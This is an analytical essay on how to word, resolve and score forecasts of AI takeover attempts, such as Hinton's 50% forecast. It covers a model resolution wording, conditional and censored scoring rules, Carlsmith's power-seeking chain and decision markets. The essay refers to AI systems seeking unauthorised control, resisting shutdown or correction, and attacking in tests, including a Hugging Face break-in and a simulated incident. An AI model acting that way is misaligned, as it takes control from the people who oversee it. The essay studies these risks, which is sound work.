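The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, before the question opened, so someone has to judge whether another Turing test meets the same standard.

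The Winograd schemas were meant to be solvable only with common sense. Language models reached 90% on the original set by about 2020 but still made elementary mistakes on other tasks, so their scores didn't show that they had common sense.

Requiring an AI to play *Montezuma's Revenge* might delay resolution for no good reason, since a model could transform the economy without anyone teaching it an old video game. A bettor in Manifold's market on weak AGI cited that requirement, and the requirement for a single system, as reasons to bet against resolution by the end of 2025.

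When that market opened, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI on 18 October 2025. In October 2025 the question was still open, and their estimate had moved to 17 October 2027. The question may have stayed open because AI progressed more slowly than they expected, or only because nobody had run the right tests.

Metaculus's more demanding question, on the first "general AI system", requires a two-hour Turing test, high scores on exam and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a model car. The question was still open in March 2026, with an estimate of September 2032, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. This question too may be resolved by a system that isn't the kind it was meant to forecast. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether that system will fall short of what the market's author would call AGI. The market stood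 at 76%, though very few people had bet on it.

One remedy for a test that no longer exists is to give judges more freedom. In Manifold's own market on the general AI question, the author and two experts can decide by majority judgement, even if nobody demonstrates the system and no developer announces it. This makes the result less predictable.

The criteria for a takeover attempt should avoid naming any test, company or type of AI, since these may not exist in 2044. They should also state their purpose, so that the panel can follow it if the literal wording stops making sense.

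### Counting deaths instead

Most existing questions about AI catastrophe don't require anyone to judge what the AI system was trying to do. A Metaculus series on global catastrophes defines one as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years, and forecasters predict whether AI would be the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament similarly defined catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

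Deaths are much easier to count than takeover attempts. Even the sceptic would accept that 800 million people had died, although the cause might be harder to agree on. But a failed attempt might kill nobody, and so might a successful one, like the gradual capture of a company and then a government that Cotra describes. A criterion based on deaths would count both as "no catastrophe". It might also count a war that people started and fought with AI weapons as a catastrophe, even if no AI system had tried to take over.

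These wordings suit Hinton's later estimate that AI will wipe out humanity, but not his Newsnight forecast, which could come true without anyone dying.

### An attempt before May 2029

If the panel used a lower threshold and ruled that the break-in at Hugging Face was a takeover attempt, the effect on the forecast would depend on whether the forecast was about the first attempt or any attempt.

The same incident can help either the sceptic or Hinton, depending on whether the criteria use "first" or "any". If the question is whether the first attempt falls between 2029 and 2044, the answer is already no. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the sceptic's 5% then gets 0.0025 and Hinton's 50% gets 0.25. If the question is whether any attempt falls between those dates, the answer will probably be yes, because another break-in on that scale is very likely. In that case Hinton still gets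 0.25, but the sceptic gets 0.90.

It is better to ask about the first takeover attempt than about any attempt, because a question about any attempt becomes too easy once one has happened. But a first attempt before the window opens, such as in 2027, should not count as "no", as if nothing had happened. The forecast needs three outcomes: the first attempt comes before the window, during it, or not by the time it closes. Each forecaster gives a probability for all three.

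Hinton still hasn't given a probability for the years before May 2029. It may matter because Cotra wrote in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden deployment within six months, more than two years before the window opens. If Hinton gives the number now, it will be a new forecast, because he has seen the events of July 2026.

### A model wording

The wording below uses whole months because Hinton did not name a day.

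When will people first have to confront an AI system trying to take over: before 1 May 2029, from 1 May 2029 to 30 April 2044, or not by then?

1. Purpose. The question is meant to establish whether an AI system tried to escape or override human control. If any term below loses its meaning, the panel follows this purpose.
2. Attempt. An AI system, or several acting together, must do all of the following:
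   - seek control of computers, money, weapons or institutions that nobody entitled to grant it has given
   - take steps to stop people from taking that control back, or from shutting down, correcting or replacing an AI system
   - carry on after at least one of its steps has failed
3. Intent. The panel decides what the steps were meant to achieve, mainly from the system's actions. It may use the system's stated reasoning as evidence. The system's ultimate goal doesn't matter, nor does any belief that its targets were simulated.
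4. Exclusions. The panel ignores events that happen entirely inside a simulation, cheating on a test without the resistance described in clause 2, and attempts that a person ordered, unless the system carries on after that person tells it to stop.
5. Confrontation. The operators, a victim or a public authority must act to stop the attempt or undo its effects. A takeover counts even if nobody does so.
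6. Date. The date is the day of the first such action, or the day people lost control if nobody acted.
7. Evidence. The panel needs records that the system could not have altered, and the findings of an investigator whose conclusions the developer cannot change. If a developer or operator refuses access, the panel decides on the balance of the remaining evidence.
8. Panel. Hinton and the sceptic each name one judge, and those two choose a third. Each judge names a successor. The majority decides.
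9. Timing. The panel rules no sooner than six months after an event becomes public and may reopen each ruling once. It accepts evidence until 30 April 2046, after which the result is final.
10. Precedents. On the evidence public by 5 December 2026, neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor the AISI test incident counts. The panel may reconsider either case if new records appear.
11. Condition. There is none. If nobody builds an AI system capable of an attempt, the outcome is still "not by the end of that period".

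## Stating and scoring the condition

The model wording has no condition because Hinton stated none, but many listeners will assume one. They may take him to mean that a takeover attempt has a 50% chance if somebody builds AI more capable than people, if AI development continues, or if nobody adopts strong safeguards. Each reading makes his 50% a conditional probability, which is the probability of an event when counting only the futures where some condition holds.

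Let c be the probability that the condition holds, p the probability of an attempt if it holds, and r the probability of an attempt if it fails. The overall probability of an attempt is

cp + (1 − c)r

If only AI more capable than people would attempt a takeover, r is zero and the overall probability is cp. With Hinton's two 50% figures from 2024, one for the arrival of such AI and one for the takeover attempt, p must then be 100%. The table shows what other chances of the AI's arrival would imply.

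| Chance of such AI by May 2044 | Chance of an attempt if it arrives, from Hinton's overall 50% | Chance of an attempt if it arrives, from the sceptic's overall 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 63% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% |

The last column shows that people can give the same 5% forecast for very different reasons. If the AI arrived in 2035, a sceptic who had given it a 10% chance of arriving would become very worried, while someone who had always expected it to arrive would stay calm.

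Hinton may instead have meant that the chance is 50% once such AI exists. If such AI has a 50% chance of arriving, his overall forecast is 25%.

The condition "if development continues" usually changes the probability less. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of halting AI development early enough to rule out an attempt. A 50% forecast that assumes no halt is then 40% overall. A halt partway through the window would also cut the observation short, which statisticians call censoring.

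Safeguards probably reduce the danger without removing it, so r is no longer zero. If the chance of an attempt is 50% without strong safeguards and 10% with them, and governments have a 40% chance of adopting them, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. But if "strong" means "strong enough to prevent an attempt", a forecaster can explain away any window without an attempt by saying that the safeguards must have been strong. A condition therefore needs resolution criteria as strict as those for the event.

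### Voiding the forecast

The standard method is to score a conditional forecast if its condition holds and to void it otherwise. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined conditional probability in a similar way, as the fair price of a bet that counts only if the condition holds. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, multiply the score by 1 if the condition holds and by 0 if it fails. With the Brier score, a forecaster who reports x therefore expects

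c[p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²]

= c[p(1 − p) + (x − p)²]

This is the formula from the rain example multiplied by c. As long as her report can't affect c, she does best to report x = p, her true conditional probability. Schervish and colleagues show that the same is true of every strictly proper scoring rule.

The scorer has to leave void forecasts out of any average. Zero is a perfect Brier score, so counting them as zeros would reward forecasters for choosing conditions that never come true.

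If c is zero, the forecaster expects the same score whatever she reports, so a sceptic who is certain that nobody will build such AI could say 0% or 100%. The incentive to report her true belief is also weak when c is small. At c = 1%, a report that is 30 percentage points away from her belief adds only 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009 to the score she expects.

Betting markets have a similar problem. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, describes a bettor who could earn 4% in a savings account. If half of all conditional bets are refunded, correcting a badly wrong price may not be worth the wait.

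Voiding a forecast also hides errors about the condition. If AI more capable than people doesn't exist by 2044, neither Hinton nor the sceptic gets a score, even if one of them had been 95% sure that it would.

### Scoring both parts

To catch such errors, we can ask each forecaster for c as well as p and score the two together. If an attempt requires the AI, there are three possible outcomes: no such AI, the AI without an attempt, and the AI with an attempt. Their probabilities are 1 − c, c(1 − p) and cp. If the AI arrives and makes an attempt, the logarithmic score is

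−ln(cp) = −ln c − ln p

The score has two parts, one for the forecast of the condition and one for the forecast of the consequence. If the AI never arrives, only the first part applies, and the score is −ln(1 − c), where c is the forecast probability that the AI arrives.

Suppose Hinton gives the AI an 80% chance of arriving and a 62.5% chance of attempting a takeover if it arrives, for an overall 50%. The sceptic gives 50% and 10%, for an overall 5%. The table shows their scores, where lower is better.

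| Outcome by May 2044 | Hinton: condition | Hinton: consequence | Hinton: total | Sceptic: condition | Sceptic: consequence | Sceptic: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such AI | 1.61 | void | 1.61 | 0.69 | void | 0.69 |
| AI, but no attempt | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| AI and an attempt | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.00 |

In the middle row the sceptic scores better overall but Hinton has the better forecast of the AI's arrival, which a single score for "no attempt" would not show.

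The split works for the same reason that a forecaster's daily rain scores add up. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that only the logarithmic score is consistent with likelihoods, the probabilities that statisticians use to compare hypotheses. The Brier score of the three-outcome forecast does not split this way, so anyone who prefers it can score the AI's arrival and its consequence as two separate questions.

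If less capable AI might also attempt a takeover, the forecast needs a fourth outcome, an attempt without the more capable AI.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith extends this kind of forecast to six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that, by 2070, certain AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do.

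The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have come true.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
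|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
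| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5% | 0.2% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The step about $1 trillion of damage is the closest to Hinton's event. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Neither figure contradicts Hinton's 50%, even though both cover 26 more years, because a takeover attempt could fail long before it did that much damage.

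A chain like this can also have a logarithmic score, which is the sum of the scores for each step up to and including the first that fails. Later steps are void, and a lower total is better. Suppose the first three steps come true but the fourth fails because the damage stays below $1 trillion. Carlsmith then scores 2.62 and the superforecasters score 1.16, mostly because he gave the fourth step 65% and they gave it 25%. Carlsmith writes that the steps are too imprecise for a prediction market, so they would need resolution criteria first.

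Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make the answer too low, an error they call the multiple stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so a longer list of steps gives a lower result. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth step, companies have deployed systems that are seeking power and have already done $1 trillion of damage. In that world, a complete loss of control should look much more likely than it did in 2021.

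A third problem is that a catastrophe might happen without all six steps, for example if someone built the systems out of curiosity rather than for profit. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low.

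The superforecasters' own answers give the objection some support. Their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the steps. Part of the gap may arise because that product uses the group's median for each step, and the product of medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products.

Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some conclusions require many steps. He also wrote a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, since he tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions. His estimate is also very sensitive to the inputs, ranging from about 1% to about 40% with low or high values for each step.

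It seems best to ask the forecaster for both step-by-step estimates and a direct overall estimate. If they disagree, the forecaster has to find out why before the scorer records either.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a forecaster says, "If somebody builds AI more capable than people by May 2044, there is a 50% chance of a takeover attempt by May 2044." The AI arrives in May 2043 and has not attempted a takeover by the deadline a year later. The condition held, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same score it would get if the AI had made no attempt in many years.

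The forecaster probably had a longer period in mind. Suppose she believes that the AI has a 50% chance of making an attempt within 15 years of its arrival, at a constant hazard rate. If it arrives in year 19, the chance of an attempt by year 20 is 4.5%. If it arrives in year 10, the chance is 37%. If it is certain to arrive in the window and equally likely to arrive at any time in it, the average chance is 28%. She would then have to report 28%, although most people would describe her belief as 50%.

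It is simpler to start the clock when the condition comes true. The question then becomes whether an attempt will happen within 15 years of the AI's arrival, provided the AI arrives by 30 April 2044. An AI that arrived in May 2043 would have until May 2058. But the result may not be known until 2059. The panel would also have to date the arrival, which may be difficult if a company keeps its best systems secret.

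Good Judgment partly solved the problem by using two deadlines. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Even an AGI built in 2070 would have 130 years to cause one. Multiplying the two figures gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes such a catastrophe by 2200.

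### "If it happens" and "if we make it happen"

A government that wants to know whether strong safeguards would prevent a takeover attempt could ask forecasters for the chance of an attempt if it adopts the safeguards and the chance if it does not. If it treated the difference as the effect of the safeguards, it could easily conclude that they raise the risk when they actually lower it, or the reverse.

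Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why with an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Forecasters estimate the number of deaths if the US government mandates masks, and the number if it doesn't. A government is most likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. So a forecaster convinced that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

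The same could happen with AI. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control, and that governments mostly adopt safeguards when they see that it is hard.

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt without safeguards | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an attempt with safeguards | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that governments adopt safeguards | 90% | 10% |

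The safeguards help in both cases. But in the futures where governments adopt them, AI is usually hard to control, and the chance of an attempt is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 55%. In the futures where governments don't adopt them, the chance is 17%. Someone who took this difference to be the effect of the safeguards would conclude that they triple the chance of an attempt. If governments adopted them regardless of how hard the AI was to control, the chance would fall from 45% to about 33%.

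Karger and colleagues instead recommend asking both how likely the outcome is as things stand and how likely it would be if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. If the policy were to start in a year, forecasters would also have to guess what the world would be like by then. But if the government doesn't adopt the policy, nobody can observe what would have happened under it, so Karger and colleagues score forecasters by how well they predict one another's answers.

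### When a forecast influences the decision

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In these markets, people bet on what will happen under each possible action, the decision maker uses the prices to choose one, and the bets on the other actions are void. *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) recommends such markets for judging whether the Democrats would do better without one of their candidates, and calls conditional probabilities "exactly what a decision maker needs".

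The proof that voiding rewards honesty assumed that a forecaster's report can't affect c, but in a decision market it can. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

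If she says so, the company chooses wind, her solar forecast is void, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she instead lies that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar. She then gets credit for correcting the solar forecast, and the company makes what she believes is the worse investment.

Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker can restore honest forecasting by giving every action some chance of selection and dividing each score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have a reason to prepare for all of them. But as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision maker must sometimes choose an action with a worse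 forecast. A government would have to leave to chance whether it adopted the safeguards it believed in, which is hard to defend if the danger is a takeover.

In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that markets like Hanson's can't reveal the effects of decisions at all. In one example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but bettors should pay more for coin B. If others find out that coin B always lands heads, they will push up its price and the market will flip it. If they find out that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the bettors will get their money back.

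A Manifold user then ran this market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B rose to about 90%.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices go wrong in such cases but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises when new information appears between the setting of the price and the decision. He therefore proposes letting insiders trade and announcing the timing of each decision just before it is made. Random decisions would also work.

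These remedies may well work for a company about to replace its chief executive. They don't help with a forecast from 2024 about safeguards a government might adopt in 2035, because eleven years of information will arrive in between. Such a forecast can still be accurate, but the government can't learn from it what the safeguards would achieve.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Hinton makes his forecasts partly so that people will act on them. If they do, and no takeover attempt happens by 2044, the sceptic gets the better score even if the warning prevented an attempt.

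*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast that makes itself incorrect a self-defeating prophecy. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80% then leads to few cases and a forecast of 20% leads to many, so no number the forecaster could publish would be correct.

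She can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both can be correct whatever the officials do, as long as the forecast affects cases only through their decision. However, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still reward dishonesty, because the forecaster may score better by provoking whichever response makes the outcome easier to predict. One remedy is to base part of her score on how well things turn out for the decision maker.

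Hinton and the sceptic could do the same for one named safeguard, such as a law that lets public inspectors shut down any AI system. Suppose Hinton gives a 50% chance of an attempt without the law and 10% with it, while the sceptic gives 5% and 4%. If no attempt occurs in the window and there is no law, the sceptic gave that outcome a 95% chance and Hinton gave it 50%, which is some evidence against Hinton. If no attempt occurs with the law in force throughout, the probabilities are 96% and 90%, so the result hardly favours either of them and can't show whether the warning succeeded or there was never much danger.

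Other evidence might show whether the law or a safeguard works. If some countries never pass the law, investigators can compare them with those that do, though countries may pass it because they face more danger. Researchers can also test AI systems with and without a safeguard. In the replay of the UK test incident, for example, Mythos 5 attacked far less often when the researchers told it not to. That is much better evidence than a quiet year that an instruction prevented attacks, although it concerns one model in a simulation.

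The forecasters have to define "it was averted" before the window opens. After any period without a takeover attempt, someone can find a law or a technical advance and credit it with preventing one. If that were enough to void the forecast, Hinton could never be proved wrong, though an attempt would still prove him right. The definition should name the safeguard, the date by which it must be in force, and the people who will judge whether it is. It should also exclude attempts that people stop partway through, since the model wording already counts those as attempts.

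The law might also take effect partway through the window, say in May 2036. Hinton's forecast of 50% without the law would then have been tested for seven of its fifteen years, and the scorer would need a way to give credit for those seven.

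## Scoring a forecast while its window is still open

Seven years without an attempt provide only part of the evidence that the full fifteen-year window would, and even the full window gives a single outcome. Hinton's 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 whether or not an attempt happens, so all the evidence will come from comparing his score with the sceptic's.

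### What one outcome shows

Under reading (a), and with no attempt before the window opens, these are the possible scores in May 2044. Lower is better.

| Outcome | Brier: Hinton | Brier: sceptic | Log: Hinton | Log: sceptic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt in the window | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 10 to 1 for Hinton |
| No attempt | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 1.9 to 1 for the sceptic |

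The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. Hinton gave an attempt a 50% probability and the sceptic gave it 5%, so the ratio is 10 if an attempt occurs. If none occurs, the probabilities to compare are the sceptic's 95% and Hinton's 50%. The difference between the two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio. After an attempt, it is 2.996 − 0.693 = 2.303, which is ln 10.

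Suppose a listener thinks either Hinton's number or the sceptic's is right, and gives each a 50% chance. If there is a takeover attempt, she should raise the chance that Hinton's is right to 10/11, or 91%. If the window closes without one, she should raise the chance that the sceptic's is right to 1.9/2.9, or 66%. A listener who started out thinking the sceptic's number was ten times as likely to be right would consider the two equally likely after an attempt.

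A window that passes without a takeover attempt is weak evidence against Hinton's forecast, because he gave that outcome a 50% chance. It would favour even a rival who had given an attempt no chance by only 2 to 1. The evidence for the sceptic would exceed what a single attempt would provide for Hinton only after four independent windows without an attempt, or 60 years.

The better forecaster can also get the worse score. The sceptic has an even chance of outscoring Hinton if the true chance is 50%, and Hinton has a one in twenty chance of outscoring the sceptic if it is 5%. The ratio compares only these two forecasts, so a better score for Hinton would not show that 50% was right. After an attempt, someone who had said 90% would outscore him by 1.8 to 1.

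### Cutting off the forecast and the observation

Few people will want to wait until 2044 for this much evidence. A scorer who finds no takeover attempt by May 2034 knows only that the first one will come later or never. This is called censoring, and a halt to AI development would also cause it.

Weather services deal with censoring every day. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, describe seven-day forecasts of when an Australian river will first reach flood level. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions when forecasters issued them, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days. Leaving out those occasions would discard most of the evidence, and waiting for a flood before scoring them could take months.

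The scorer cuts off the forecast and the observation at the same date, τ. She keeps the forecast's probabilities for every date up to τ and combines the rest into one outcome, "not by τ". She treats the observation the same way, then applies an ordinary proper scoring rule.

The rule stays proper because the scorer will see either a date up to τ or "not by τ", and the forecaster's honest belief about that observation is the cut-off forecast. An ordinary proper rule gives the forecaster the best expected score for reporting it. Taggart and colleagues call such a score locally proper because it rewards honesty only about the dates before τ. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for medical forecasts, where patients often leave a study before the event.

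The method gives the same score to two forecasters who disagree only about dates after τ. A forecaster who puts his whole 50% in the final year of the window will have a perfect logarithmic score of 0 in May 2034, better than the sceptic's. Jonkers and colleagues point out that a study that follows patients for two years can't test a forecast of their risk over five years without extrapolating.

### Two formulas

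Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event has happened by date s, and let f(s) be the rate at which that probability is growing at s. If the event happens at a date t before τ, the censored logarithmic score is

−ln f(t)

If it has not happened by τ, the score is

−ln(1 − F(τ))

The other score has a longer name, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. To see how it works, imagine asking every day whether the event has happened yet. Each day the forecast gives a probability of "yes", and each day the answer is yes or no, so the day has a Brier score. The threshold-weighted score adds these up until τ:

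∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

The term 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the event and 1 from the event onwards. "Threshold-weighted" means that dates before τ get full weight and later dates get none. The result is in years if we measure time in years, and lower is better for both scores.

Both formulas work without a special rule for an event that never happens. The term 1 − F(τ) covers both "later" and "never". In the integral, the indicator stays at 0, which leaves only F(s)² to integrate up to τ. F doesn't have to reach 100%, so Hinton can put some probability on "never".

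Without a cut-off, the second score would fail for a forecast like his. If he puts his other 50% entirely on "never", F stays at 0.5 after 2044, and every further year adds 0.25 to his score whether or not there has been an attempt, so the total is infinite either way.

### Hinton and the sceptic in May 2034

We can score both forecasts at year 10 (May 2034), five years into the window. Under reading (a), with constant hazard rates, Hinton's rate is 0.0462 a year and the sceptic's is 0.00342. Hinton's forecast therefore gives a 20.6% chance of an attempt by then, and the sceptic's gives 1.7%.

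If no attempt has happened yet, Hinton's censored logarithmic score is −ln 0.794 = 0.231 and the sceptic's is −ln 0.983 = 0.017. The likelihood ratio is 0.983/0.794, or 1.24 to 1 in the sceptic's favour.

Now suppose an attempt happened in May 2032, year 8. Hinton's f(8) is his hazard rate multiplied by the chance of three years without an attempt before then, 0.0462 × 0.871 = 0.0402. The sceptic's is 0.00342 × 0.990 = 0.00338. The ratio is about 12 to 1 in Hinton's favour.

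| Situation in May 2034 | Log: Hinton | Log: sceptic | Threshold-weighted, years: Hinton | Threshold-weighted, years: sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt so far | 0.231 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.0005 |
| Attempt in May 2032 | 3.21 | 5.69 | 1.40 | 1.95 |

We shouldn't compare Hinton's 3.21 with his 0.231, or any other scores in different rows of the logarithmic columns, because the score after an attempt depends on the unit of time. If we measured in months, both forecasters' scores in the bottom row would rise by ln 12, or 2.48. The gap between them would stay the same, and the likelihood ratio measures that gap.

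Each year without a takeover adds a forecaster's hazard rate to their logarithmic score, which is 0.046 for Hinton and 0.003 for the sceptic. The scorer can therefore publish a score every May without counting any year twice. Hinton's score would be 0.231 in 2034, and ten more years without a takeover would add 0.462, bringing his final score to 0.693.

| Date | Ratio for the sceptic if no attempt has happened yet | Ratio for Hinton if the first attempt happens on that date |
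|---|---|---|
| Year 5 (May 2029) | 1 | 13.5 |
| Year 10 (May 2034) | 1.24 | 10.9 |
| Year 15 (May 2039) | 1.53 | 8.8 |
| Year 20 (May 2044) | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The last column already includes the quiet years before the attempt. Early attempts favour Hinton most because fewer quiet years have counted against him by then. The 10 to 1 for the whole window lies between these figures because it takes into account that an attempt happened but ignores the date.

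The same arithmetic can score the seven years before a law takes effect in May 2036. If no takeover happens in those years, Hinton scores 0.323 and the sceptic 0.024, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.35 to 1 in the sceptic's favour.

Spreading Hinton's 50% evenly over the fifteen years again changes little: the ratio after five quiet years is 1.18 rather than 1.24.

The two scores can rank forecasters differently on a single case. If an attempt came in the last ten weeks before May 2034, Hinton would lead by about 11 to 1 on the logarithmic score, but the sceptic would have the better threshold-weighted score, because the sceptic's daily forecasts would have been excellent for almost five years and bad for only ten weeks. Both scores still reward honesty on average. For a single forecast about a single event, the logarithmic score seems the better choice, because the gap between two forecasters'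 scores directly measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other.

### Why the quiet cases have to count

It may seem fairer to score only forecasts whose event has already happened, since only then do we know the date. Taggart and colleagues show what goes wrong in an experiment with invented data. They simulate 10,000 products, each of which fails after three stages that last three months, two months and one month on average. The lengths vary at random, and five imaginary forecasters predict when each product will fail:

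- Lucy knows only how failure times vary across all products.
- Muli also knows how long the product's first stage lasted.
- Hannah knows the lengths of the first two stages.
- Penny knows what Hannah knows, but thinks that the last stage takes half as long as it really does on average.
- Omar knows it too, but thinks that the last stage takes three times as long as it really does.

Hannah makes the best use of the most information, so any sound score should put her first. The table gives average scores in months.

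| Scoring method | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny, too early | Omar, too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only products that failed within 4 months | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.13 |
| All products, cut off at 6 months | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| All products, cut off at 12 months | 1.34 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

In the top row, the scorer looks after four months and counts only the 21% of products that have failed, and Penny scores better than Hannah. Products that fail early tend to have had a short last stage, so Penny's mistaken forecast fits them well. The scorer has left out the many products that were still working, which would have revealed her mistake. When Taggart and colleagues count every product and also cut off the forecasts at four months, Hannah scores better.

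A review of AI warnings in 2034 could easily repeat the error by scoring forecasts of a takeover attempt only if one has happened. Hinton would then lead the sceptic by at least 10.9 to 1 whenever the forecasts were scored, and his forecast would not count against him if no attempt had happened. Someone who had said an attempt by 2034 was certain would score even better.

A subtler mistake is to cut off the observation but not the forecast. The survival-CRPS, a published score, uses the whole forecast when the event happens before τ, but only the part up to τ when it doesn't. A forecaster is therefore penalized for probability she put after τ if the event happens before τ, but not otherwise. This rewards early predictions, and with a cut-off at two months, Penny again beats Hannah.

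Jonkers and colleagues warn against another shortcut, using a forecaster's own probabilities to adjust for what nobody observed. They tested it in simulations where they knew the true distribution. Under some scores that take this shortcut, the true forecast ranked last of five, behind four forecasts they had designed to exploit it. The true forecast ranked first in every test under their own scores. So if observation stops in 2034, the scorer must not use Hinton's probabilities for 2034 to 2044 to fill in those years.

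The cut-off still matters when every forecaster is imperfect. In the table, Omar beats Muli at six months but loses to him at twelve. Omar's extra information helps with early failures, but his habit of predicting too late hurts his score more as time goes on. Hinton and the sceptic should therefore fix their scoring dates and scoring rule in advance.

### Medians, quartiles and expected dates

All these scores need a probability for every date up to the cut-off, and we had to invent most of Hinton's probabilities. Many forecasters give only a summary, such as the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening (the median) or the average of the dates they consider possible (the expected date). Taggart and colleagues prove that a scorer can judge medians and quartiles while the window is still open, but not expected dates.

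Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that an attempt will come in year 6. One thinks that otherwise it will come in year 12, and the other says year 22. Their expected dates are

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 12 = 6.6

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 22 = 7.6

A scorer who stops at year 10 will see either an attempt in year 6 or no attempt. The two forecasters give these observations the same probabilities, so any report has the same expected score for both. No scoring rule can therefore make 6.6 the best report for one and 7.6 the best for the other.

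Medians avoid the problem because redistributing the probability that lies after the cut-off can't change a median that lies before it. Both forecasters have a median of year 6. If a forecaster's median lies after the cut-off, the scorer treats it as "not by τ".

If a forecaster gives any chance to a takeover attempt never happening, the expected date (the average of the possible dates) is infinite. A forecaster who expects an attempt "on average in 2038" has therefore either ruled out "never" or left it out of the average.

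### Scoring reading (c)

Quartiles are useful for reading (c), under which Hinton's window is a central 50% interval with a 25% chance on either side. His two dates are then his quartiles, and we can score them without inventing a hazard rate. For a 50% interval from l to u, the interval score is

¼(u − l), plus l − t if the event comes before l, or t − u if it comes after u

The penalty is a quarter of the interval's width, plus the distance by which the interval missed the event date, if it did. To score a window that is still open, we replace every date later than τ with τ, including the interval's endpoints l and u and the event date.

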